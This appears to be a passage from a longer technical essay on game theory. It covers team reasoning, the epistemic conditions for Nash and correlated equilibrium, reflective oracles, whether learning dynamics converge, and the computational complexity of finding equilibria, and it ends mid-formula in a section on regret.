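The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden each developed a theory in which the players start from a different question. Instead of asking "What should I do?", each asks "What should we do?" and then does its own part. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set out the reasoning step by step. In the basic case, the following must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on:

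- Each player thinks of the group as a single agent.
- Each player wants to maximise the same function U, which measures how well the group does.
- Exactly one profile maximises U.

Each player should then choose its own option from that profile. In Hi-Lo, U is the shared payoff, so both players choose A. In the prisoner's dilemma, if U is the total payoff, both cooperate.

Caring about the group is not enough to get this result. In Gold and Sugden's example of a prisoner's dilemma, both players get 8 if they both cooperate and 6 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players want to maximise the average payoff, they face the following game.

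| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

This game has the same structure as Hi-Lo. (D, D) is still an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone lowers the average from 6 to 5. These players are team benefactors but not team reasoners, a distinction that *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* (Petersson, 2016) takes from Bacharach. A team benefactor chooses its own option for the good of the group, while a team reasoner first chooses a whole profile.

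A team reasoner may not know whether the other player is one too. In Bacharach's theory, each player reasons as part of the team with probability ω and otherwise acts alone. In the game above, a player who acts alone defects. If team reasoners cooperate, the expected average payoff is 6 − 2ω + 4ω², and if they defect it is 6. Cooperating is therefore better for the team when ω is above ½.

With the usual payoffs, cooperating is better for the team at any ω, because even one cooperator raises the total payoff from 2 to 3. A team reasoner would therefore cooperate even with a player who is certain to defect, and get 0. Sugden avoids this by having players reason as a team only if they have grounds to believe that the others will too.

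The theory fits some evidence better than the standard account does. According to Gold and Sugden, between 40% and 50% of participants typically cooperate in one-off, anonymous prisoner's dilemmas played for money, and the overwhelming majority choose the better option in Hi-Lo. But the Hi-Lo result has other explanations. For example, a player who expects the other to choose at random would also choose the better option.

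### Whether team reasoning assumes the answer

Team reasoning seems to turn two players into one optimiser, but Petersson objects that treating them as a single agent changes which game is being played. A single agent choosing between four profiles does not face a prisoner's dilemma, since nobody can defect against it. The game theorist Ken Binmore similarly argues that if the payoffs already reflect everything that matters to each player, a rational player has to defect, and a player who cooperates must have been playing a game with different payoffs.

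Gold and Sugden reply that reasoning about how to achieve a goal always presupposes an agent whose goal it is. Standard game theory assumes that this agent is an individual, but the payoffs alone do not show this. Gold and Colman add that even an individual can be divided into selves at different times, whose preferences may conflict. If we can treat those selves as one agent, we need a reason not to treat two people as one.

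This is a good defence of team reasoning as a way to think, but it does not show that two separate optimisers combine into one. The players maximise U together because each already uses a rule that maximises U over whole profiles. The theory explains how they can act as one agent without a central controller, as long as they agree on U and exactly one profile maximises it, but it does not give them a reason to think as a team. Gold and Colman doubt that rationality alone could provide one, and suggest that morality might.

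Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, argue that not every Nash equilibrium is a joint action. If two people overfish a lake because each does better by taking more, neither intends that "we" exhaust the lake. An observer could still predict the result from their incentives, so regular behaviour in games is not enough to show that the pair has a shared aim.

### Efficiency and existence

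The table shows which pure profiles each approach accepts when the players are maximisers and the team's function is the total payoff.

| How players compare profiles | Prisoner's dilemma | Hi-Lo | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player switches alone | (D, D) | (A, A) and (B, B) | None |
| Everyone chooses the same option | (C, C) | (A, A) | (H, H) and (T, T) |
| Any group can switch together | None | (A, A) | None |
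| The team picks a unique best profile | (C, C) | (A, A) | None |

In matching pennies, player 2 loses whenever both players choose the same option, so player 2 is indifferent between (H, H) and (T, T). The team has no unique best profile because the players' payoffs always sum to zero.

Every finite game has a profile with the highest total payoff, and any such profile is efficient. But the prisoner's dilemma shows that no rule can always return a profile that is both efficient and safe from players who switch alone, because the only profile safe from such switches is (D, D), which is inefficient. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, and the game has no strong equilibrium. Kantian players and team reasoners do reach an efficient profile in this game, but only because they don't act on the chance to gain by defecting alone.

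Team reasoning can also fail to give an answer when the players' interests coincide perfectly. If (A, A) and (B, B) both give each player 2 and the other profiles give each player 0, no profile is uniquely best. Dropping the uniqueness requirement would not help, because one player might choose A and the other B.

An enforceable agreement can remove the conflict in the prisoner's dilemma by changing the payoffs. If the agreement penalises defection by 2, a lone defector gets 1 and mutual defection gives each player −1. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, and (C, C) is a strong equilibrium.

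## What the players must believe about one another

Nash equilibrium is defined by comparing payoffs, without reference to beliefs. But a player who chooses at the same time as the others has to act on some belief about what they will do, and rational players with mistaken beliefs can fail to reach any equilibrium. In Hi-Lo, suppose player 1 expects player 2 to play B, and player 2 expects player 1 to play A. Each plays the best reply to what it expects, so the outcome is (B, A) and both get nothing.

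Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what rational players would have to know for an equilibrium to follow. It is enough for them to know each other's choices, because each choice is then a best response to the others, as the definition requires. But this is a strong assumption, as Aumann (1987) had already pointed out in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. Player 1 has reason to play its part in an equilibrium only if it expects player 2 to do the same, and vice versa, so the usual justification looks circular.

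### Mutual and common knowledge

Aumann and Brandenburger call a player rational if it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, and say that a player knows something if the player assigns it probability 1. A fact is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. Mutual knowledge is weaker than common knowledge, because the players need not know that the others know the fact.

Aumann and Brandenburger use an example with the payoffs of Hi-Lo to show that a player can know what the other will do without being certain that the other is rational. Both players are about to choose B, and each knows that the other will. But player 1 thinks there is a 50% chance that player 2 considers A and B equally likely. If player 2 did believe that, choosing B would be irrational, because player 2 would expect 1 from A and only ½ from B.

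The choices in this example still form an equilibrium, because B is the best reply to B, even though neither the players' choices nor their rationality is common knowledge. Several economists, including Aumann and Brandenburger themselves, had written that equilibrium analysis rests on common knowledge.

### An equilibrium between conjectures

Players rarely know each other's choices for certain. A player's conjecture is its set of probabilities for what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for two players assumes mutual knowledge of three things:

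- both payoff functions,
- the fact that both players are rational, and
- both players' conjectures.

The two conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, in which player 2's conjecture about player 1 serves as player 1's mixed strategy, and vice versa.

Player 2 knows player 1's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that player 1 is rational. Player 2 therefore gives positive probability only to options that are best responses to player 1's conjecture. The same holds with the players swapped, so each conjecture gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, which is the condition for a mixed equilibrium.

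The players' beliefs form an equilibrium, but their actual choices need not. In matching pennies, suppose each player thinks the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, and both know this. Heads and tails then have the same expected payoff, so either choice is rational. If both show heads, every condition of the theorem holds, but player 2 has lost and would have won with tails. Neither player tossed a coin, so the probability of ½ describes only each player's uncertainty about the other's choice.

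Suppose the pair's decision rule returns every profile that the players might choose under the theorem's conditions. In finite games this rule always returns at least one profile, because Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium that can serve as the players' conjectures. But the rule is much less selective than the Nash sum. Although it still returns only (D, D) in the prisoner's dilemma, it returns all four profiles in matching pennies and in Hi-Lo. In Hi-Lo, players who each expect the other to choose A with probability ⅓ are indifferent between their options, so two rational players with the same goal, who know each other's payoffs and beliefs, can still choose (A, B) and get nothing.

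It may also seem odd to assume that one player knows another's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. They add that they don't want to read too much into the example.

### Three or more players

In a game with three players, a player can have beliefs about how the other two players' choices are related. Suppose players 1 and 2 play matching pennies while player 3 chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. In the only Nash equilibrium, the coins are independent and match half the time, so the bet has an expected payoff of 1½ and player 3 chooses the guaranteed 2.

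Now suppose player 3 thinks that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but that the coins match with probability ¾. The bet is then worth 2¼, so player 3 takes it. Player 3 can expect this without suspecting the others of colluding. In Aumann's example, someone who knows that two people attended the same business school, but not what it teaches, might expect them to act alike. All three players are rational and agree on how likely each coin is to show heads, but those probabilities and player 3's bet do not form a Nash equilibrium.

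Aumann and Brandenburger use two stronger conditions to ensure that all the players agree about what each one might do. The players' conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information does. The payoffs and the players' rationality still need only be mutual knowledge. Under these conditions, the shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

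Together, the two conditions prevent player 3 from thinking that the coins tend to match. Player 1 knows its own choice, but if its conjecture about player 2 is common knowledge, that conjecture must be the same whether player 1 is about to show heads or tails. Under the common prior, player 1's choice therefore gives no information about player 2's. Player 3 starts from the same prior, so it must also treat the two choices as independent.

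Mutual knowledge of the conjectures would not be enough, even with a common prior. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a case in which player 3 still takes the bet, and explain how to extend it to any finite number of levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows".

They also give a version that needs neither a common prior nor common knowledge. Instead, they directly assume that the players agree about what each individual is likely to do and treat the others' choices as independent. They think this version is less interesting because these assumptions are not about what the players know. In 2014 Christian Bach and Elias Tsakas weakened the conditions differently, by imposing them only on certain pairs of players instead of the whole group.

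The original conditions for three or more players are also stronger than they look. If the payoffs are common knowledge as well, every option that the shared conjectures allow is a best response to beliefs that are common knowledge, so everyone's rationality becomes common knowledge too. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium, and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Polak, 1999) is about this connection.

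### Correlated equilibrium

In his 1987 paper, Aumann assumed only a common prior and common knowledge of rationality, not that players know each other's conjectures. His assumptions lead to correlated equilibrium, which is broader than Nash equilibrium.

Suppose that chance picks a profile according to known probabilities and tells each player only its own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by doing something other than what it was told, provided the others do as they were told. For player 1, this means that for every option a it might be told to choose, and every alternative a′,

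Σ p(a, b) × [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where p(a, b) is the probability of the profile (a, b) and the sum runs over player 2's options b.

Aumann's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose chance picks each profile except the crash with probability ⅓. A driver told to go straight knows the other will swerve, and gets 7 instead of 6 by obeying. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight (7 + 0)/2 = 3½, so this driver obeys too.

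Each driver's expected payoff is 5. The game's two pure Nash equilibria give payoffs of (2, 7) and (7, 2), and its mixed equilibrium gives each driver 4⅔. No average of these gives both drivers 5, because that would require a total of 10 and no equilibrium has a total above 9⅓.

In Aumann's theorem, the players' ordinary private information replaces the messages from chance. He describes the situation as a set of possible states of the world, each specifying everything that anyone might be uncertain about, including every player's choice. Each player knows only part of this information. If every player is rational in every state, the probabilities that the common prior gives to the profiles form a correlated equilibrium.

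In every state, a player's choice is at least as good as any alternative, given what the player knows. It is therefore at least as good on average over all the states in which the player makes that choice, which is the inequality above. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium can arise in this way from some pattern of information.

### One prior but two utility functions

Aumann's players share a prior but not a utility function, so their total payoff can fall short of what a single agent would achieve. In chicken, the correlated equilibrium with the highest expected total has both drivers swerving half the time and each going straight alone a quarter of the time, for a total of 10½. A single agent maximising the total would make both drivers swerve and get 12. That is not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who was sure that the other would swerve would go straight. In the prisoner's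 dilemma, the shared prior makes no difference. A player told to cooperate always gains by defecting, so the only correlated equilibrium is (D, D).

To act as one agent, the players would have to choose their actions together as well as share a utility function. In Hi-Lo, the players have the same payoffs, yet choosing the worse outcome (B, B) for certain is still a correlated equilibrium.

Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the common prior controversial. Aumann defends it by contrasting probabilities with tastes, since people can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is but not what their own tastes should be. He argues that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. But a prior is what a person believes before the information arrives, so having the same information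 doesn't explain why two people's priors should agree.

Aumann shows how much depends on the assumption with a zero-sum game. The table gives player 1's payoffs.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Centre** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The only equilibrium is (Top, Left), where player 1 wins 1. Suppose both players expect to end up in one of the four cells with a 9 or a −9, and each thinks it will win with probability ⅔. Each then expects 9 × ⅔ − 9 × ⅓ = 3. Player 1 would get only 2 from Top, and player 2 would get only 2 from Left, so both are acting rationally. But one player's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both be right to expect to win 3, and no single agent could hold both beliefs. The common prior makes the pair more like one agent in this respect, because it prevents the players from betting against each other merely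 because their opinions differ.

### Levels of reasoning

The phrase "higher-order game theory" has two meanings. Hedges, Escardó and Oliva use it for functions that take other functions as inputs, as selection functions do. It can also refer to players' reasoning about how other players think. The two meanings are independent, since a selection function can describe a player who has never thought about anyone else's beliefs.

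In the post *My take on higher-order game theory*, Nisan uses the phrase in the second sense and arranges players in a hierarchy.

| Order | What the player predicts | What the player does | Result when two of them meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Picks the option with the best worst case | Maximin |
| 1 | The other's action | Plays a best response | Nash equilibrium |
| 2 | How the other will respond | Optimises against that response | Pareto optimum |

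In chicken, a player of order 0 swerves, because swerving guarantees at least 2. A player of order 1 does the opposite of what it expects the other player to do. A player of order 2 facing a player of order 1 goes straight, because it knows the other will predict this and swerve.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players of orders 0 and 1 defect. But a more sophisticated player could commit to cooperating with a probability that is 51% of the other's probability of cooperating. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 1 if both defect, loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 when the other cooperates. If the other player cooperates fully, it loses 1 and gains 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so full cooperation is its best response. The committed player's expected payoff is then 2.49 and the other's is 1.02, which is Pareto efficient but lopsided.

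The hierarchy's last step, from Nash equilibrium to Pareto optimum, is still only a plan. In the post, Nisan describes a player of order 2 that always plays a best response to its opponent, but says that it reaches only a Nash equilibrium against itself. Nisan promises a different player of order 2 that would reach a Pareto optimum, but leaves its construction for later.

The 51% rule shows one reason the step is difficult. If both players use it, their probabilities of cooperating must satisfy p = 0.51q and q = 0.51p. The only solution is p = q = 0, so both defect. If each player instead matches the other's probability, any shared probability is consistent, including zero. Nisan scores players by the worst consistent result, so matching does no better.

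A more generous rule does work, in which each player cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9 times the other's probability. The only solution is then p = q = 1, so both cooperate. However, this rule gets only 2 against a best responder, whereas the 51% rule gets 2.49. Nisan wants a player that does as well as possible against players of order 1 and also reaches a Pareto optimum against itself, so it would have to be tough with some opponents and generous with others. Reaching a Pareto optimum therefore depends on whether the players' commitments are compatible, and thinking one level deeper doesn't ensure that they are.

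Moving up the hierarchy can even lower the players' payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, show that in some games two players who follow the maximin decision rule both do better than they would in any Nash equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma becomes such a game if each player has a third, destructive option, E.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
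| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, −1 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **E** | −1, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

Cooperating (C) is always better than E, so no rational player uses E, and mutual defection (D, D) is still the only Nash equilibrium. But a maximin player guards against the other player using E anyway. Cooperating guarantees at least 0, while defecting could lead to −1, so two maximin players cooperate and get 2 each.

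Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that such cases persist under small changes to the payoffs, provided both players have at least two options and one of them has at least three. Maximin also requires less of the players, who need to know only their own payoffs and don't have to agree on one of several equilibria.

Still, the cooperation in this example is a lucky side effect of caution. If we remove E, which neither player uses, defecting guarantees more than cooperating, and both maximin players defect. With E in the game, a maximin player gets 0 against a defector, who gets 3. But maximin players are not always exploited. Hargreaves Heap and Seven find other symmetric games in which the maximin player does at least as well as the Nash player when the two meet.

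### Programs that predict each other

All these results take the players' beliefs as given. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, it is not obvious that they can form accurate beliefs. Each might try to predict the other by running its code, but then player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and neither program ever finishes. The problem is worse in matching pennies, where two deterministic players who predicted each other correctly would both win, which is impossible because the game allows only one winner.

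*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this with an imaginary device called an oracle, which answers questions that ordinary programs can't. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program returns 1 with probability above p, even if the program in question consults the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it says yes whenever the true probability is above p and no whenever it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

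The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above ½, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer either way would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly ½, which is consistent with the oracle's rule.

A player with two options can use the oracle to maximise its expected utility. Scale the utilities so that they lie between 0 and 1, and write a program that returns 1 with probability

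½ + ½ × (expected utility of option 1 − expected utility of option 0).

This probability is above ½ exactly when option 1 is better, so the player asks the oracle whether it is above ½ and chooses option 1 if the answer is yes.

In matching pennies, a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and option 1 is heads. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1's expected utility is q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so the formula gives q. Player 1 in effect asks the oracle whether player 2 is more likely to show heads than tails, and shows whichever is more likely. Player 2 asks the same question about player 1 and does the opposite. The answers are consistent only if both players show heads half the time, which is the game's mixed equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle, and neither player set out to randomise.

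Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the probabilities of players who consult an oracle form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions reflectively. The players get Nash equilibria for two reasons. They judge each option by what it would cause, so they hold the others' behaviour fixed, unlike replicas who reason evidentially. The oracle also randomises independently each time it answers, so it can't give the players the kind of shared signal that correlated equilibrium allows.

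Every Nash equilibrium of a game comes from some reflective oracle. In Hi-Lo, one oracle leads both players to A and another leads both to B. The players are perfect maximisers who predict each other as well as possible, but they can still end up at (B, B), because the equilibrium they reach depends on the oracle they share.

### Beliefs that include the truth

Players who don't know each other's code have to start by considering a range of strategies the others might use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked in 1993 when such players' beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to what the others actually do. A player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others' strategies, so the range must include the best responses to beliefs about that same range.

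A narrow range of strategies can meet this condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown round and then defect, or will defect for good as soon as anyone else does. The best reply to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, perhaps one that starts defecting a round earlier. Finding a wide range that meets it is much harder, and for years most results were proofs of impossibility.

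*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a range of strategies that contains every strategy a computer program could follow, along with the best responses to every reasonable prior over the range. If players with such priors repeat a known game forever, they come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. They also reach approximate Nash equilibria in unknown games if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs and acting as if it were true.

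These are equilibria of the whole repeated game, so they do not have to repeat the equilibrium of a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, patient players could cooperate throughout by using grim trigger strategies, or they could defect throughout.

Most of this work treats each player as separate from the world it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies reflective oracles, and a new variant called reflective universal inductors, to agents that count themselves as part of that world. The oracles again allow the agents to hold consistent beliefs about each other. But consistent beliefs lead to Nash equilibrium only if each agent holds the others' behaviour fixed when it compares its options. An embedded agent has to predict its own actions along with everything else, so it could instead treat its own action as evidence about theirs, like the replicas who cooperate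 in the prisoner's dilemma.

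## Whether learning players reach the equilibrium

Players who cannot work out an equilibrium in advance might still find one by adjusting as they play. Flint's definition of an optimising system suits such players because it covers systems that move to a small target set from many starting points and return to it after a disturbance. Here the system is the pair of players, and the natural target is the set of the game's equilibria.

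### Improving one player at a time

Some finite games have a potential, a single function whose change equals the gain of whichever player switches strategy. If the players in such a game take turns, and each switches whenever it can gain, every switch raises the potential, so they never return to a strategy profile they have left. Since there are finitely many profiles, the switching has to stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium, where nobody gains by switching alone. The players reach it even if they know nothing about the potential or each other's payoffs.

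This is why players who take turns always return to (D, D) in the prisoner's dilemma, which makes the pair an optimising system even though both players would prefer (C, C).

When a game has several equilibria, as Hi-Lo does, the starting point and the order of moves determine which one the players reach. If one player switches by accident and the other moves next, the pair can go from (B, B) to (A, A), or from (A, A) to (B, B). The pair always returns to an equilibrium, but half of the profiles are equilibria, and the pair does not reliably return to the better equilibrium.

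The players also have to move one at a time. If both switch to a best response at the same time, they go from (A, B) to (B, A) and back forever. Either switch alone would have raised the potential, but the two together leave it at zero.

### Gradient steps that spiral outwards

Players whose options are numbers can adjust gradually by taking gradient steps. In each step, a player moves its number in the direction that raises its payoff, by an amount proportional to the payoff's slope. The two Cournot firms from earlier have a smooth, concave potential. If both start at zero output and change it at each step by 0.1 times the slope, each produces 1.2 after one step and 3.89 after ten, close to the equilibrium output of 4.

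Now take the earlier game in which two players pull the product xy in opposite directions, and let player 1, who chooses x, be the one who wants it low. If both take steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their new numbers are

x′ = x − 0.1y and y′ = y + 0.1x.

When we square these and add them, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²).

Each step therefore multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium at x = y = 0 by √1.01, or about 1.005. After 100 steps the players have circled the equilibrium about one and a half times, and their distance from it has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64.

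Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. A thousand steps of size 0.01 multiply the players' distance from the equilibrium by 1.05, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the players move in a circle. If they take turns, so that player 2 responds to player 1's new number instead of the old one, they stop spiralling outwards but keep going round the equilibrium. Each player moves in the direction that would help it if the other stayed still, but they reach the equilibrium only if they start there.

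### A cycle in fictitious play

These players respond only to each other's current numbers. In fictitious play, which dates from the early 1950s, each player instead chooses a best response to the other's whole record, as if the other were picking options at random, each with its past frequency. In two-player zero-sum games, both players' frequencies converge to an equilibrium. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which they do not converge.

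In one version of Shapley's game, each player names 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 wins a point if the numbers match. Player 2 wins a point if its number is one higher than player 1's, with 1 counting as one higher than 3. In the only equilibrium, both players name each number with probability ⅓. But players who start at (1, 1) go through the profiles

(1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 1)

and then return to (1, 1) and start again. They stay longer at each profile than at the one before, because a longer record takes more new evidence to outweigh. The stays eventually grow by about 47% each time. Recent play therefore always makes up a large part of the record, and the frequencies never settle.

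Still, the players do better as a pair in the cycle than they would at the equilibrium. Every round of the cycle has a winner, whereas only two-thirds of rounds do at the equilibrium.

### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

Economists later found similar failures for many other ways of learning. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, trace these failures to what the players know. They call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on its own payoff function and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. They prove that no uncoupled rule in a broad class converges to equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a single equilibrium are considered. This holds even if the players are not trying to improve their payoffs.

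One of their proofs uses a game with three players, who each have two options. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each option with probability ½.

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly. To keep player 3 indifferent, player 1's equilibrium probability has to move a little, say to 0.51. The other two stay at ½.
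2. If the rule converges in this new game, player 1 must stay still when it is at 0.51 and the others are at ½.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and player 1 does not know player 3's. It must therefore stay still at that point in the original game too, where 0.51 is a mistake.
4. The same is true of every player, so near the equilibrium nobody corrects its own small errors.

The players could still respond to each other's errors, but that alone would not draw them steadily towards the equilibrium. A rule that did so would have to shrink the volume of any small region of starting points around the equilibrium. At the equilibrium, the rate of shrinking is the sum of the rates at which the players correct their own errors, which is zero.

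The theorem assumes that the rule is smooth and deterministic, uses only the current strategies, and converges at a steady proportional rate once it is near the equilibrium. It does not apply to players who know everyone's payoffs, because they can compute the equilibrium and move towards it. Uncoupled rules can also reach the equilibrium in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where each player can work out the other's payoffs from their own.

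Aumann and Brandenburger showed that rational players who know their own payoffs and each other's choices are already at an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that players who use the same information to adjust their choices may, by contrast, never reach one.

*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that, with randomness and a memory of two rounds, players can eventually reach a pure equilibrium and stay there in every finite game that has one. Each player repeats its last choice if no player's choice changed between the last two rounds and its own was a best response. Otherwise it picks an option at random. If players remember only the last round, no uncoupled rule of this kind works in every such game.

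Given unlimited time, this pair meets Flint's definition whenever the game has a pure equilibrium. After a disturbance, the players search again. But in Hi-Lo they are equally likely to stop at (A, A) and (B, B), because they use payoffs only to decide when to stop. The search is also slow. If each player has two options and there is only one equilibrium, it takes about a million rounds on average with ten players and about a trillion with twenty.

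### A ring of equilibria

Knowing everyone's payoffs does not remove every obstacle. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, allow the players to use any information about the game. They require the players to move continuously and deterministically, and to stay still at every equilibrium. They then call a rule Nash convergent if there is one function of the mixed profile that

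- falls over time whenever the players are not at an equilibrium, and
- has the same value at any two equilibria that belong to one connected set.

A pair with such a function would be minimising a single quantity as it learned. Milionis and colleagues prove that no Nash-convergent rule exists for this game:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
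| **3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine pure profiles are equilibria: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1). Each differs from the next in only one player's option, as does the last from the first. If that player mixes the two options in any proportion, the result is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed ring.

Suppose the function existed. The profiles where it is very low would form a thin band around the ring, and the players' movement would eventually carry every mixed profile into that band. The space of mixed profiles has no holes, so we can shrink the ring to a point within it. The movement would carry every stage of this shrinking into the band. It would leave the ring itself in place, because the points on the ring are equilibria, so the ring would shrink to a point inside the band. This is impossible because the band has a hole in the middle.

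However, the theorem does not prove that some players must fail to reach an equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, note that there are rules for this game under which the players always reach one. To see how this is possible, suppose every point of a disc moves straight up, more slowly near the edge and not at all on it. Every point ends on the edge, but a function that falls all the way along a path from the bottom of the edge to the top cannot have the same value at both ends.

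The lack of such a function matters for robustness. The system always returns to its target, but arbitrarily small disturbances can keep taking it far away. A tiny inward push at the bottom of the disc makes a point travel all the way to the top, and further tiny pushes could move it round the edge to the bottom again.

A system's chain recurrent set consists of the states it can return to with the help of arbitrarily small pushes. In the 1970s Charles Conley proved that every deterministic process of this kind has a function whose value falls over time whenever the state is outside this set. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, propose using the set instead of the Nash equilibria to describe where learning leads. Every pair of learners could therefore be said to minimise something, though the set can be too large to serve as a target. In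 matching pennies, a standard rule that shifts probability towards options doing better than average makes the players cycle, and the set contains every mixed profile.

The theorem also depends on a coincidence in the payoffs that lets the equilibria form a ring. Almost every game is nondegenerate, meaning that it has no such coincidences, and its equilibria are separate points. For these games, Milionis and colleagues give a Nash-convergent rule that picks one equilibrium, moves straight towards it, and slows to a stop at any equilibrium on the way. Their theorem still extends to a range of games around the one in the table if every approximate equilibrium must also be a resting point. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* gives this version for approximations of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Neither version covers random rules.

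### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Players who go directly to an equilibrium must first find it. Computer scientists have shown that this is hard even with two players, in the sense that the problem is complete for a class called PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, which can be found by following a path to its end, but the path may be exponentially long. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

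If learners whose steps are easy to compute always reached an equilibrium quickly, a computer could find equilibria quickly by simulating the learners. Under the usual assumption that PPAD-complete problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium, have no fast algorithm, such learners must be slow in some games or never reach an equilibrium in them. This argument concerns the worst case, and it does not rule out convergence that takes exponentially many steps.

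Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein found another limit, based on communication instead of computing time. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* explains it with 100 diners who each choose between two restaurants and care about who else goes where. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and each diner knows only their own preferences. In the worst case, the diners have to reveal almost all of these preferences to find even an approximate equilibrium, and they reveal very little in each round. The limit may not apply to games with more structure. For example, commuters who care only about how many others take their road have far less to reveal.

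Finding an equilibrium remains difficult when teammates share a goal but face an opponent. Two players with the same payoffs can find an equilibrium by looking for the highest payoff in the table. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, add a third player who wants that payoff to be low. Finding an approximate equilibrium is then complete for CLS, a class within PPAD whose problems come with a function that falls at every step towards a solution, though reaching one may still take very many steps.

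Anagnostides and colleagues also study symmetric contests between two sides. They prove that if both sides use the same learning algorithm, it cannot always reach even a local equilibrium, where neither side can gain noticeably from a small change, in polynomial time unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. The result does not cover sides that use different algorithms, or contests with payoffs that make an equilibrium easier to find, such as those where each side's payoff is concave in its own choice.

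Biggar and colleagues (2026) ask whether the steps of a Nash-convergent rule can be easy to compute in every nondegenerate game. For the rule that heads straight for one equilibrium, the answer is almost certainly no. A single step gives the direction of the equilibrium, and they show how to search a given line for equilibria quickly. If the rule's steps were easy to compute, equilibria would therefore be easy to find.

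They also show that if every nondegenerate game had an easily computed learning rule, together with an easily computed function that fell as the players learned, PPAD would be no harder than CLS, which most researchers doubt. Such a pair would act like one optimiser with an explicit objective. If only the rule has to be easy to compute, the question is open. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that such rules would make PPAD easy, but they also show that the usual kind of proof is unlikely to work, because a rule could look uninformative at every point an investigator had time to check and still lead to an equilibrium.

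### Regret and long-run averages

The main reply to these results is that learners can reach weaker kinds of equilibrium if we look at their whole history of play. After T rounds, player 1's average regret is

max over a of (1/T) × Σ [u₁(a, bₜ) − u₁(aₜ, bₜ)],

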